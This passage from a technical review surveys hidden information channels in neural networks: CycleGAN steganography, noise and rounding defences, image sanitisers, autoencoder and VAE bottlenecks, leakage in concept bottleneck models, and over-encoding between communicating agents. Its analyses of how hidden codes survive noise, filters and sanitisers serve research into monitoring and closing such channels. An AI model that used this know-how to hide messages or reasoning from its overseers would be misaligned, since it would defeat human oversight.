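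Another test, also with equal weights, used computer-rendered human figures. The network had to replace one figure with another in the same pose. Adding noise reduced sensitivity from 6.5 to 1.1 and translation error from 32.5 to 22.2. Each image has a single correct translation, so F has no surplus detail to hide. Bashkirova and colleagues were therefore surprised to find signs of hiding. A many-to-one mapping encourages hiding but does not seem necessary for it.

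They chose the noise strength by eye, taking the lowest level at which the rebuilt photographs lost details that a map cannot show, such as road texture. This gave about 7.7 grey levels for GTA and Google Maps and about 13 for the human figures. At 7.7 levels, the network had stopped rebuilding visible texture, but a faint signal in a 256 × 256 image could in theory still carry about 2,400 bits.

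Sensitivity and the honesty gap can both mislead. A network trained with noise will show low sensitivity if it has stopped hiding information, but also if it has learned a code that survives noise, as networks trained to hide messages can. The honesty gap can be small because the reconstructions were poor to begin with. This probably happened with UNIT, a related translation system, whose gap on GTA was only 6.4 although its sensitivity was 362 and its overlap 0.044.

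With the guess discriminator, the label maps still held hidden information about road markings. The same network labelled the green part of a truck as vegetation and the white part as building, and G rebuilt a rough likeness of the truck from these wrong labels. Bashkirova and colleagues attribute the error to a lack of such trucks in the training images. Faint noise could not have removed the information about the truck's colours, because it was carried by the visible choice of class.

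### Rounding at several strengths

Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, systematically varied the strength of the noise. One network in their system labels street scenes from the Cityscapes driving data set, and a second rebuilds each photograph from the labels. The first network passes the second 20 scores per pixel, one for each class. Unlike in an ordinary CycleGAN, the labelling network also trained on correct labels.

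They rounded every score to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels before passing it to the second network. Rounding provides no usable gradient for training, so they computed the labelling network's updates as if the scores had not been rounded. Reconstruction quality is measured in decibels, and higher is better.

| Levels per score | Segmentation overlap | Reconstruction quality |
|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 39.4% | 25.4 dB |
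| 16 | 43.3% | 25.5 dB |
| 8 | 42.9% | 24.5 dB |
| 4 | 45.1% | 25.3 dB |
| 2 | 7.7% | 24.4 dB |

Without the reconstruction task, the labelling network reached 40.2%. Adding the task therefore made the labels slightly worse when there was no rounding and better when there was, except that rounding to two levels ruined them. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt infer from the better labels that rounding had largely removed the hidden signal.

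The reconstruction figures make this doubtful. With four levels per score, a pixel's 20 scores can carry 40 bits, more than the 24 bits of its original colour. With two levels, they can still carry 20 bits, and the second network rebuilt the photographs almost as well as before. The labels had become nearly useless by then, so the network was using something other than correct labels.

Gaussian noise gave the reverse pattern. Noise with 100 times the power of the scores cut reconstruction quality to 18.7 dB, which means much less information can have arrived, but the overlap was 39.5%, no better than without noise. Across nine noise strengths, the overlap varied between 38.7% and 42.1% without a clear trend.

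The 45.1% is probably overstated as well. It is the best result from 14 disturbances, chosen on the same 500 images that produced the score, and each disturbance has only one result. Most of the gain came from traffic signs, trucks, buses and trains, which the plain network never detected at the reduced image size.

### Filters and denoisers

Because the hidden signal found by Chu and colleagues consisted of fine detail, a filter that removes only fine detail might do less damage than noise. Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, placed an image-denoising network between the two generators. They used the system to turn daytime driving scenes into night scenes, then trained a segmentation network on the results. These images worked better as training data than images from plain CycleGAN and from two other translation systems, MUNIT and DRIT.

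In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) compared such a denoiser with Gaussian noise and a simpler filter on microscope images of cell nuclei. Marking nuclei by hand is slow, so they generated training data instead. A program drew random ellipses as a mask, one generator turned the mask into a microscope image, and the other turned the image back into a mask. In an extreme case with plain CycleGAN, the image showed one nucleus, yet the second generator rebuilt a mask full of them. The discriminator did not prevent this because a microscope image looks about as realistic with nuclei left out.

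Their filter uses the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG, to write an image as a sum of waves from broad to fine. It removes the finest half of the waves and turns the rest back into an image. The filtered image goes only to the generator that rebuilds the mask, while the discriminator still receives the unfiltered one.

Utz and colleagues then trained a separate network to find nuclei, using the generated images and rebuilt masks, and tested it on real images. They ran each method three times. The scores below combine the share of reported nuclei that were real with the share of real nuclei the network found. A perfect score is 100. The strict test requires a closer match in shape.

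| Method | Varied nuclei | Varied nuclei, strict | Uniform nuclei | Uniform nuclei, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CycleGAN | 68.6 ± 4 | 43.3 ± 4 | 92.1 ± 4 | 77.3 ± 13 |
| Low-pass filter | 74.0 ± 1 | 67.4 ± 1 | 94.1 ± 1 | 85.7 ± 9 |
| Gaussian noise | 50.3 ± 37 | 44.5 ± 36 | 79.1 ± 28 | 61.1 ± 52 |
| Denoiser | 74.7 ± 2 | 62.4 ± 7 | 90.3 ± 2 | 82.6 ± 10 |

On the varied nuclei, the filter raised the share of reported nuclei that were real from 74% to 94%, while the share of real nuclei found fell from 64% to 61%. The generated images also resembled real ones more closely than those from plain CycleGAN. Adding noise seemed to remove the hidden signal, but the results varied widely from run to run, probably because noise made training unstable.

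The denoiser scored as well as the filter on the easier test with varied nuclei, but some rebuilt masks still contained nuclei that were missing from the image. The task score can therefore improve while the hidden channel remains partly open. Utz and colleagues saw no such extra nuclei with the low-pass filter, but they judged this by looking at the images. The filter adds no noise to the low frequencies it keeps, so a network could in principle learn to hide information there.

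### Giving the information an open route

Chu and colleagues had also suggested adding a fourth channel to the map, beside red, green and blue, where F can store the details openly. Wu and colleagues combine a similar idea with noise. Their StegoGAN addresses a problem that arises when maps contain place names and photographs do not. To recover a map after translating it to a photograph, plain CycleGAN has to hide the names in the photograph. It also adds made-up names to the maps it generates from photographs, because the discriminator is trained on maps that have them.

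StegoGAN uses a small extra network to mark the features of a map that have no counterpart in a photograph. It sends these features directly to the generator that rebuilds the map, rather than through the photograph. Faint noise added to the photograph makes any copy of them hidden there unreliable, and a penalty limits how much is sent directly.

On French maps, the share of pixels within two levels of the correct colour rose from 15% with plain CycleGAN to 66% with StegoGAN. On brain scans of healthy people, wrongly drawn tumour pixels fell from 21.9 to 1.1 per 10,000. The penalty on using the bypass needs careful tuning. Without it, the network could send everything through the bypass, and the maps looked much less real. When the penalty was too high, StegoGAN again drew motorways that did not exist. The comparisons vary the bypass but not the noise, so they do not show how much the noise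 contributed.

### Why the translations improved

In these systems, the hidden details are useless to anyone who wants a map, so losing them does not harm the legitimate task. Hiding also defeats the purpose of the cycle loss. If F can hide a photograph in any map, the loss stays low even when F draws a car as a tree, and training does little to correct the map. Once the hidden channel no longer works, a wrong map leads to a wrong reconstruction, and training can correct the error.

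The nuclei experiment supports a narrower version of this account. With the filter, the generated images still differed from the ellipses the program had drawn, but the rebuilt masks now matched the images, so the network trained on these pairs received fewer false labels.

Bashkirova and colleagues mention another benefit of adding noise to a network's input, unrelated to hidden information. The noise penalises abrupt responses to small changes, so the network learns smoother boundaries and overfits less. Their experiments cannot separate this effect from the loss of the hidden signal. The street-scene results suggest that one can occur without the other, since the best labels came with almost unchanged reconstructions, and the noise that damaged reconstruction most did not improve the labels.

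Dharna and colleagues describe CycleGAN's hidden signal as a full-resolution blueprint of the photograph, but none of these experiments measured the signal's size in bits, before or after the disturbance. Researchers could test directly how much information survives by adding a tree to a random half of the photographs and training a new network to tell from the disturbed map which photographs had the added tree. The network's accuracy would give a lower limit on the surviving information.

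### Image sanitisers

A sanitiser alters every incoming picture to destroy any message hidden in it. The sender is a message-hiding program that does not learn during the test, but researchers know the message, so they can check what the receiver recovers.

Robinette, Moyer and Johnson (2023), in *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models*, report that plain noise and filters work against older hiding methods, though they greatly reduce image quality, but fail against methods based on neural networks. Their earlier sanitiser, *SUDS* (2023), compressed each picture into a short internal code and rebuilt it, which removed the hidden information but blurred complex images. The newer sanitiser adds heavy noise, then restores the picture with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images. This halved the mean squared error.

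A picture counts as sanitised if it still correlates with the original at 0.95 or more and the recovered secret correlates with the true one at 0.30 or less. The sanitiser met this standard for secrets hidden by three different methods, two of them based on neural networks. The second limit still allows some information through. For independent Gaussian values, a correlation of 0.30 corresponds to about 0.07 bit per value, or some 200 bits in one of the 32 × 32 colour images used.

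Frants and Agaian (2025), in *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways*, directly measured bit errors in messages hidden with Pulsar, a program that embeds messages in images while a diffusion model generates them. They hid 65,536 bits in each of 64 images. Their sanitiser adds a little noise, changes the image in the direction that most disrupts a diffusion model's reconstruction, and then removes the noise.

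A message counted as recovered if at most 48% of its bits were wrong, which is a generous standard because guessing gets 50% wrong. By this standard, adding and removing a little noise without the targeted change left 92% of the messages recoverable, JPEG compression at quality 90 left 11%, and the stronger version of the full method left none.

If errors are independent, the average error rates correspond, by the formula 1 − H(p), to a capacity of about 8,800 bits per image without any disturbance, 170 after the simple noising and denoising, 40 after JPEG and 6 after the full method. By this estimate, the simple pass removed about 98% of the capacity, even though it barely reduced the number of recovered messages.

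Changing the pictures more visibly did not always remove more of the hidden messages. A slight blur changed the pictures more than JPEG at quality 90, by a measure of perceived difference, but stopped only 12.5% of the messages. The full method caused less visible change than the blur and took about 83 milliseconds per image, compared with about two for JPEG. It also had the advantage of using the same diffusion model that had generated the images, which a real warden may not be able to do.

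## Training experiments with autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together to reproduce their input. The encoder turns an image, a text or a recording into a list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the code alone. Training reduces the difference between the input and the reconstruction. Engineers usually keep the code short, making it a bottleneck that only the most useful information fits through. The photograph-to-map-to-photograph loop has the same structure, except that an autoencoder has no discriminator to constrain what the code looks like.

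A short code can carry a lot of information. Suppose one number in it records the brightness of a picture as 0.73. If the encoder outputs 0.7300418 instead, a person who reads two decimals sees the same brightness, but the decoder can use the digits 0418 for something else. With unlimited digits, one number could hold every pixel of the picture. *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information* (2019) proves that the mutual information between an input and a continuous code computed from it by a fixed rule is infinite. The reasoning is that if the code's range is divided into bins, each halving of the bin width adds about one bit, and the halving can go on forever. Real computers store numbers with limited precision, which caps the information. At 32 bits per number, a code of 128 numbers can carry at most 4,096 bits.

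### Noise and the size of the code

Adding noise to the code scrambles these fine digits. But by Shannon's formula, the encoder can overcome any fixed noise by enlarging its output, unless something penalises large numbers. With a noise power of 1, raising the standard deviation of a code value from 1 to 10 raises its capacity from 0.5 bits to 3.3 bits, and raising it to 1,000 gives 10 bits.

*Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (2014) gives a formula that makes this escape easy to see. If the decoder only multiplies the code values by weights and adds them up, the average squared error is

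error without noise + N × (sum of the squared decoder weights)

where N is the noise power. Multiply every code value by 10 and divide every decoder weight by 10. The output without noise stays the same, but the second term falls to a hundredth. Training lowers the total error, so it pushes the networks in this direction.

A penalty on the size of the code's numbers doesn't work alone either. In an experiment on handwritten digits, *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) scaled down the values in a 128-number code after every round of training and enlarged the next layer's weights to compensate. Without noise, the error rate did not change until the values became too small for the computer to represent accurately. With noise, the error rate rose steadily as the values shrank. So a bottleneck needs both noise and a limit on the size of the values.

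*How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues, 2026) describes a text generator in which two opposing pressures affect the size of the code values. An encoder compresses text into a code, a decoder rebuilds the text's representation from a noisy copy, and a diffusion model learns to generate new codes. Rebuilding favours large values because they stand out from the noise, while the diffusion model's error grows with the square of their size, which favours small ones. The researchers varied the standard deviation of the noise and scored the generated text for similarity to real text, with 100 as the best score. The score was 0.6 at a noise level of 0.1, 81.7 at 1 and 89.1 at 3. At 4 it dropped to 0.4, because the size penalty outweighed the benefit of a larger code and the decoder could no longer rebuild the text accurately. Moderate noise improved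 the legitimate task, as it did in some of the image experiments, but the best noise level was close to one that caused total failure.

Another solution is to make the noise grow with the signal. *SAME* (2026), a music autoencoder, divides the code by its running standard deviation and adds noise of 5% of that standard deviation during training. Enlarging the code doesn't let it carry more information, because the noise grows equally. Each value can carry at most about 4.3 bits by Shannon's formula. After training, the noise drops to 0.1%, which raises the limit to about 10 bits. The decoder could not learn a code in those finer digits during training, but a newly trained receiver could.

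The encoder's last layer can also limit the size of the code's values by keeping them between 0 and 1. Adding noise during training then pushes the values towards 0 and 1, where they are easiest to tell apart. *Understanding Dropout* (2013) describes an earlier system for finding similar documents that used this effect to produce binary codes. *An analysis on the use of autoencoders for representation learning* (2020) demonstrates it with a code of seven values for documents described by 1,836 yes-or-no features. Once each value is close to 0 or 1, the code can distinguish 128 groups of documents and carries about seven bits. The network has learned to quantize its own output, so the message can still be read despite the noise.

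### The KL term as a price for information

A variational autoencoder (VAE) builds noise and a size penalty into its objective. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a noise level σ for every code value, and the decoder receives a random number drawn from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far this distribution is from a fixed reference, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one code value it is

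KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). Large means raise the first term, and low noise raises the last.

If an encoder always uses σ = 0.1 and its means average zero with a variance of 0.99, the average of μ² + σ² is 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, which cancels the −1. This leaves −½ ln 0.01 = 2.30 nats, or ½ log₂ 100 = 3.32 bits. If the means also follow a normal distribution, Shannon's formula gives the same figure for the information that gets through: ½ log₂(1 + 0.99/0.01) = 3.32 bits.

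The average KL can never be lower than the mutual information between input and code, but it can be higher. If the encoder in the example used only two means, +0.995 and −0.995, the code would carry just one bit, while the average KL would still be 3.32. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, call the average KL the rate, R, and place the information between two limits:

H − D ≤ I ≤ R

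H is the entropy of the data, and D, the distortion, is the reconstruction error, measured as the information still missing for an exact copy. The upper limit is useful to a warden because it covers every possible receiver and hidden encoding, including unknown ones. However, it holds only while the noise is on, and many systems pass on the mean μ without noise after training.

The KL term penalizes information without capping it. Doubling the means of the encoder in the example adds about one bit of information and 2.1 bits of penalty. Halving its noise to 0.05, with the means adjusted slightly to keep the total variance at 1, also adds one bit of information but only one bit of penalty. Training therefore favors encoding any bit, covert or legitimate, that lowers the reconstruction error by more than it raises the penalty. *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) replaces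 the Gaussian noise with a specially constructed kind that makes it possible to calculate the exact amount of information instead of an upper limit.

### Rate against reconstruction error

Multiplying the KL term by a factor β changes how heavily training penalizes information in the latent code. Alemi and colleagues trained 12 kinds of VAE on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, with β between 0.1 and 10, in 209 runs. The table shows the results for one design at four values of β, with the results converted to bits per image.

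| β | Rate | Reconstruction error | What the decoder drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 225 | 6.9 | Nearly exact copies |
| 0.15 | 174 | 12 | The same digit in the same style |
| 1 | 8.9 | 107 | Usually the same digit with a similar stroke width, but other details |
| 1.1 | 0.0006 | 116 | Digits unrelated to the input |

The first rate greatly overstates how much information the code carries. The best model in the study described the images in about 116 bits each on average, so their entropy can't be higher than that. A code can't carry more information about an image than the image contains. The ceiling of 8.9 bits at β = 1 is much more informative. Naming one of ten digits takes 3.3 bits, which leaves at most 5.6 bits for everything else, visible or hidden.

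At β = 1.1, the channel was closed, but the legitimate task had failed completely, and the network redrew an 8 as a 3. This failure, known as posterior collapse, tends to occur when the decoder is powerful enough to do without the code. The decoder here drew each pixel from the pixels it had already drawn, and its digits looked convincing even though they were unrelated to the input. The usual training score, the sum of rate and reconstruction error, hardly reveals the failure, since it was about 116 bits at both β = 1 and β = 1.1.

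Alemi and colleagues recommend reporting rate and distortion separately. They also tried setting a target rate directly. On a small artificial data set whose true hidden variable carried 0.72 bit, a VAE trained in the ordinary way passed on only 0.0003 bit. The same model passed on 0.72 bit when they penalised departures from a target rate of that size.

The timing of a size penalty also affects the quality of the text. When Meshchaninov and colleagues applied the penalty from the first training step, the code shrank before the encoder had learned anything useful, and the text scored 0.4. When they began training without the penalty and introduced it over 50,000 steps, the text scored 67.

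### Vector quantization

Vector quantization sets a hard limit on how many bits an encoder can pass to a decoder. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced an autoencoder with a codebook, a learned list of vectors that the encoder and decoder share. The system replaces each vector from the encoder with the nearest one in the codebook and passes only that to the decoder. For colour images of 128 × 128 pixels, the code had 32 × 32 positions and the codebook had 512 entries. Choosing one of 512 entries takes nine bits, so the whole code takes 32 × 32 × 9 = 9,216 bits. The original image takes 128 × 128 × 3 × 8 = 393,216 bits, about 43 times as many. The rebuilt images looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

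Scaling up the encoder's output adds no capacity here, because the decoder still receives one of the same 512 vectors. But the output can grow faster than the codebook adapts during training, so van den Oord and colleagues added a penalty that keeps it near the chosen codebook entry.

They had also tried a more gradual method, in which the code begins as a blend of codebook vectors and settles on single ones over time. This failed when they trained the networks from scratch, because the decoder always learned to undo the blending and no quantization took place. A blend is still a continuous value, and a network trained with approximate rounding can learn to use its fine digits, so the values the decoder receives have to be rounded exactly.

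A code with few bits can still convey a lot if the decoder has learned the typical structure of the data. In a further test on scenes from a computer-generated maze, the code had three positions with 512 options each, or 27 bits. The decoder rebuilt the layout of the room and the nearby walls, and filled in textures that the code did not specify. As with the numbered greeting telegrams, a sender and receiver could also agree on other meanings for these 27 bits. The same applies to any discrete code, including the English text that some autoencoders use as their bottleneck.

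### What the available bits are used for

A bottleneck limits only the total number of bits, and training favours the details that lower the loss most per bit. If a hidden detail lowers the loss more per bit than a visible one, a tighter bottleneck removes the visible one first.

Voice conversion systems make a recording of one person sound like another. They use a bottleneck to keep the words in the code and drop the original speaker's identity. *AUTOVC* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the decoder a separate description of the speaker during training. Since the decoder already has this information, repeating it in the code wastes space, and a sufficiently narrow bottleneck should remove it.

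To test this, they trained a classifier to recognise which of 40 speakers a code came from. Guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. The last column gives the minimum information about the speaker that the codes must contain for the classifier to reach its accuracy, assuming all speakers are equally common. Full identification takes 5.3 bits.

| Bottleneck | Code values per second | Reconstruction error | Speaker recognised | Bits about the speaker |
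|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 16 | 34.6 | 7.5% | 0.05 |
| Normal | 125 | 8.6 | 12.0% | 0.14 |
| Wide | 4,000 | 3.9 | 70.5% | 2.9 |

The normal width removed most of the speaker's identity with a moderate increase in reconstruction error, while the narrow one quadrupled the error and removed little more. This comparison is weakened because the classifier was tested on its own training recordings, so its accuracy may partly reflect memorisation, and because the wide model lacked one of the training penalties. In a separate comparison with 20 speakers, a classifier identified the speaker with 14.2% accuracy from the normal-width code and 45.1% from the code of an older system, which had trained its encoder to fool a speaker classifier.

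The right bottleneck width depends on the data. *A Comparative Analysis Of Latent Regressor Losses For Singing Voice Conversion* (2023) found that a bottleneck reported as adequate for speech let through considerable information about the singer's identity when used on singing. *VaSAB* (2023) notes that different types of voice need different widths and proposes a bottleneck with adjustable width.

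A well-chosen bottleneck width removes only the information that the decoder receives from elsewhere. According to *Unsupervised Speech Decomposition via Triple Information Bottleneck* (2020), the AUTOVC design can convert only timbre, the characteristic sound of a voice. Habits of rhythm and intonation count as content, so they may pass through and help identify the speaker. Quantization has the same limitation. *Non-Parallel Voice Conversion for ASR Augmentation* (2022) quantizes its code and still trains the encoder against a speaker classifier to prevent leakage. *Quantifying Source Speaker Leakage in One-to-One Voice Conversion* (2025) shows that an investigator with full access to a conversion system can narrow down who the original speaker was.

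### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models assign a meaning to each value in the code. One network scores named concepts, such as "black wings" or "curved beak", in a picture of a bird. A second network predicts the species from these scores alone, so people can check the reasoning and correct a wrong concept. The scores are usually soft, meaning probabilities between 0 and 1, and their fine digits are an obvious place for a covert channel, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose a model has only the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. The first network can score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs, and the second can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores.

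Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a network can leak information without being rewarded for it. They trained a network to recognise fours and fives in a set of handwritten digits that contained neither. A second network then used the first network's scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even. Correct scores would have been the same for every digit, so accuracy should have been 50%. It was 69%, because a digit's score depends on how much it resembles a four or a five, and this resemblance gives some information about which digit it is.

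They then replaced the concepts with arbitrary ones, each splitting the images in two along a random boundary. The next table compares soft scores with yes-or-no values on the odd-or-even task. The bit values show the minimum information about the answer that each accuracy implies, with a maximum of one bit per image.

| Random concepts | Accuracy, soft | Bits, soft | Accuracy, yes or no | Bits, yes or no |
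|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2% | 0.02 | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 80.6% | 0.29 | 72.2% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 82.7% | 0.34 | 73.3% | 0.16 |
| 100 | 92.4% | 0.61 | 78.3% | 0.24 |

By this estimate, reducing the scores to yes or no removed between half and two thirds of the information. The rest remained because many meaningless concepts together still describe an image fairly well.

Leakage grows when the model lacks a concept it needs and both networks train together. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task in which the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and gave the model concepts for only two of them. When those two agree, they determine the answer, and when they differ, it depends on the third, so concept values that encode only the two signs allow 75% accuracy. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%. Adding a free, unlabelled value to the code did not stop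 the leakage, because the model did not reliably encode the missing concept there. Training the concept values to be uncorrelated did not stop it either.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) measured how much performance drops when the fine digits are blocked. The tasks were identifying 200 bird species from 112 concepts and predicting a hospital warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". In the joint soft models, a weight sets the importance of correct concepts relative to correct answers during training. The hard models draw a yes or no for each concept according to its probability and average the answers over 200 draws. A concept prediction counts as correct only if every concept is right.

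| Model | Birds: concepts | Birds: species | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, weight 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% | 38.7% | 48.0% |
| Soft, weight 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft, weight 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, concepts in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

With a weight of 0.01, the soft model almost never got all the concepts right for a bird, yet it identified the species as accurately as the other models did. Its scores had come to carry hidden information about the species. Corrections by a person confirmed this. Replacing the scores with the true concepts erased the hidden information and made the jointly trained soft models less accurate, while the hard models improved with corrections.

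Models with hard concepts scored 3.2 percentage points lower than the best soft model on birds and 1.4 points lower on the hospital task. Most of this loss came from predicting each concept separately. When the network predicted the concepts one after another, using the earlier ones to predict each new one, the gap shrank to one point on birds and disappeared on the hospital task. This increased computing time on the hospital data from 24 to 173 seconds per training round.

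These results don't show that yes-or-no values would resist a sender that adapts. In the hard models, the second network trained on the true concepts, not on the first network's output, so the two could not develop a code. Naming one of 200 species takes 7.6 bits, which 112 yes-or-no concepts can easily carry. If the networks trained together, the first could learn to signal the species to the second through mistakes in the concepts, which rounding would not remove.

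How the rounding is done also matters. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used concepts that carried no information about the answer. Soft scores still gave high accuracy, but rounding them reduced it to about 50%, as expected for uninformative concepts. The researchers also ran the concept network several times with random parts switched off, to measure its uncertainty, and averaged the results. Averaging soft scores still leaked information, but rounding each score before averaging did not.

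More recent work has focused on measuring leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that training a score to predict a concept does nothing to keep other information out of the score. *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures concept-to-label leakage. For each concept, this is the share of the label's entropy that the predicted score explains minus the share that the true concept explains, with negative results counted as zero. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports averages of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.108 for a version with probabilistic concepts, from one run each. If the label had an entropy of three bits, these would be about 0.16 and 0.32 excess bits per concept.

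A low value on this measure can be misleading. A third design had a value of only 0.002, but it predicts the label directly from the image, so it doesn't need to pass information through the concepts. The measure also examines only one concept at a time, so it can miss a label encoded jointly in the last digits of two scores that each look random on their own. *Measuring What Matters* adds a measure for pairs of concepts, but this would miss a code spread over three.

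*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests all the scores together. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels no longer carry information about an image or its class, and retrains the model. Any accuracy above chance must then come from leakage. A model that uses continuous scores and needs no human concept labels leaked strongly, while the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

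Dividing the bottleneck into stages can make leakage harder. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) considers a model that reaches its answer through a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own concepts. In a single layer, on the order of d random concepts are enough to keep the classes separable, where d is the number of values that describe the image. A tree with m decision points needs that many at each point, or m times as many in total. If the total number of concepts is fixed, each decision has fewer scores in which to hide extra information.

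## Training experiments with agents that learn to communicate

Agents that share a reward can develop a code that nobody designed, which researchers call emergent communication. In a typical experiment, the sender sees something the receiver needs to know, such as which of three landmarks is the target, and sends a message that has no fixed meaning at the start. The receiver then acts, and both agents earn a reward if the action is right. When the messages happen to vary with the target and the receiver responds to them, the reward goes up and training strengthens both behaviors.

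Such coincidences are rare, so learning by trial and error is slow. Training works better when the receiver's errors can be traced back through the message to the sender's weights, but this requires messages that vary smoothly. A small change in the sender's output usually leaves a yes-or-no message unchanged. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) therefore let agents exchange real numbers during training and rounded each message to a single bit only after training.

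A real number can carry much more than one bit. A sender could output 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 to name one of four targets. This works in training, but rounding turns 0.2 and 0.4 into 0, and 0.6 and 0.8 into 1, so the receiver can no longer tell the members of each pair apart. Foerster and colleagues call this over-encoding.

Over-encoding resembles a covert channel in that training rewards the agents for putting information into fine differences that the designers did not want them to use. But the channel is openly meant to carry messages, and the designers know in advance which differences are surplus. The extra information also helps with the legitimate task, so removing it lowers the score, whereas a street map is no worse without the photograph hidden in it.

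### Irregular signals become binary

*Communications that Emerge through Reinforcement Learning Using a (Recurrent) Neural Network* (Shibata, 2017) reviews a 2005 experiment that showed how noise changes the code that agents learn. The experiment placed a sender and a receiver on a ring. The sender could sense the receiver's position but could not move. It sent two real numbers, one after the other, and the receiver then moved. Both earned a reward if the receiver arrived close to the sender without overshooting.

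Without noise, the agents solved the task in one step from any position, using signals that varied irregularly with the receiver's location. This code worked poorly in a noisy environment. When Shibata added noise during training, each signal became almost binary, although the training did not directly reward binary values. From the two signals together, the receiver could determine which quarter of the ring it was in, which was enough for it to reach the sender in one step. Two bits still got through the noise, much as they did in the autoencoders whose codes became binary.

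### The discretise/regularise unit

Foerster and colleagues built the same effect into a component that they call the discretise/regularise unit. The sender outputs a real number m, and the unit passes on

- in training: Logistic(N(m, σ))
- in use: 1 if m > 0, otherwise 0

N(m, σ) is a random number from the normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. With σ = 2, an m of 0 gives outputs anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.98, while an m of 10 nearly always gives more than 0.99. To get a message through the noise in training, the sender therefore has to use large positive or negative values, which also survive rounding.

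The researchers tested this on a riddle in which prisoners enter a room one at a time and can communicate only through a light switch. They go free if one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited. With three prisoners, the agents learned to use the switch to show whether one or two had already been there. Adding noise split the message values m, which otherwise clustered around the middle, into two groups.

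The unit can pass about one bit at a time during training. Outputs between 0.01 and 0.99 correspond to inputs across a range of about 10. If two values must be six standard deviations apart for the receiver to distinguish them reliably, then with σ = 2 they must differ by 12, slightly more than the range allows. But two values at opposite ends of the range are still five standard deviations apart, so a receiver would confuse them less than 1% of the time.

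The paper's appendix first says that "two bits" fit into this range, but later says that the channel effectively transmits only one. The second figure is correct, and "two bits" is probably a mistake for "two values". Two bits would require four values and therefore a range of 36. Better coding could not make up the difference because, by Shannon's formula, a signal confined to a range of 10 can carry at most about 1.4 bits under this noise.

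The estimate also assumes that the receiver cannot distinguish between outputs below 0.01, or between outputs above 0.99. The logistic function does not itself destroy information. Inputs of 20 and 40 both give outputs just below 1, but the outputs differ in the ninth decimal place, and a sufficiently precise receiver could use that digit to obtain a second bit. Ordinary 32-bit numbers lose this difference near 1 but keep the corresponding difference near 0, between the outputs for −20 and −40. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the agents sent information this way.

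### The noise needed depends on the reward

Another game used handwritten digits. Each of two agents saw one digit and had to guess the other's. They exchanged one bit per step, so Foerster and colleagues could allow one to four bits by changing the number of steps. With one bit, a receiver can identify at most two of the ten digits correctly, which limits accuracy to 20% if all digits are equally common. Two bits raise the limit to 40%, and four bits have 16 combinations, enough to identify every digit.

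With σ = 0.5, six standard deviations are only 3, so about four values fit into the range and each training message can carry two bits. When the game allowed one message, the agents evidently used the extra capacity, because their score after rounding was only about 0.7 times their training score. When it allowed four messages, their score after rounding was higher than their training score. The agents had nothing to gain from extra bits, and the switch to rounded messages also removed the noise.

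Rounding always lowered the score when there was no noise, but never did when there was enough, even in the short games where over-encoding would have helped the agents. The noise an engineer needs therefore grows with how much the agents can gain by sending more, so a level tuned on an easy task may leave surplus capacity on a harder one. Each of these ratios is an average of three runs. They do not measure how much the noise hurts task performance, because heavy noise could lower the training score and the final score together.

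### Rounding from the first step

An engineer can also round messages throughout training by using the straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding when computing the sender's updates, as in the street-scene experiment with rounded scores. Over-encoding then cannot develop.

*An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues, 2022) compares this method with four that use noise. Two of them are the discretise/regularise unit and the Gumbel-softmax, in which the sender sets the probability of each bit and training replaces the random draw with a smooth approximation. The other two are versions of these with exact rounding added during training.

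In the first game, five agents each received a number from 0 to 255, sent one message, and then had to say whether all the numbers were the same. In the second, a speaker had to direct a listener to one of three landmarks, and the score was more negative the farther the listener stayed from that landmark. In the third, ten agents had to compare numbers that were either 0 or 1, but half the time an error flipped one random bit of each message. The scores are averages over five runs.

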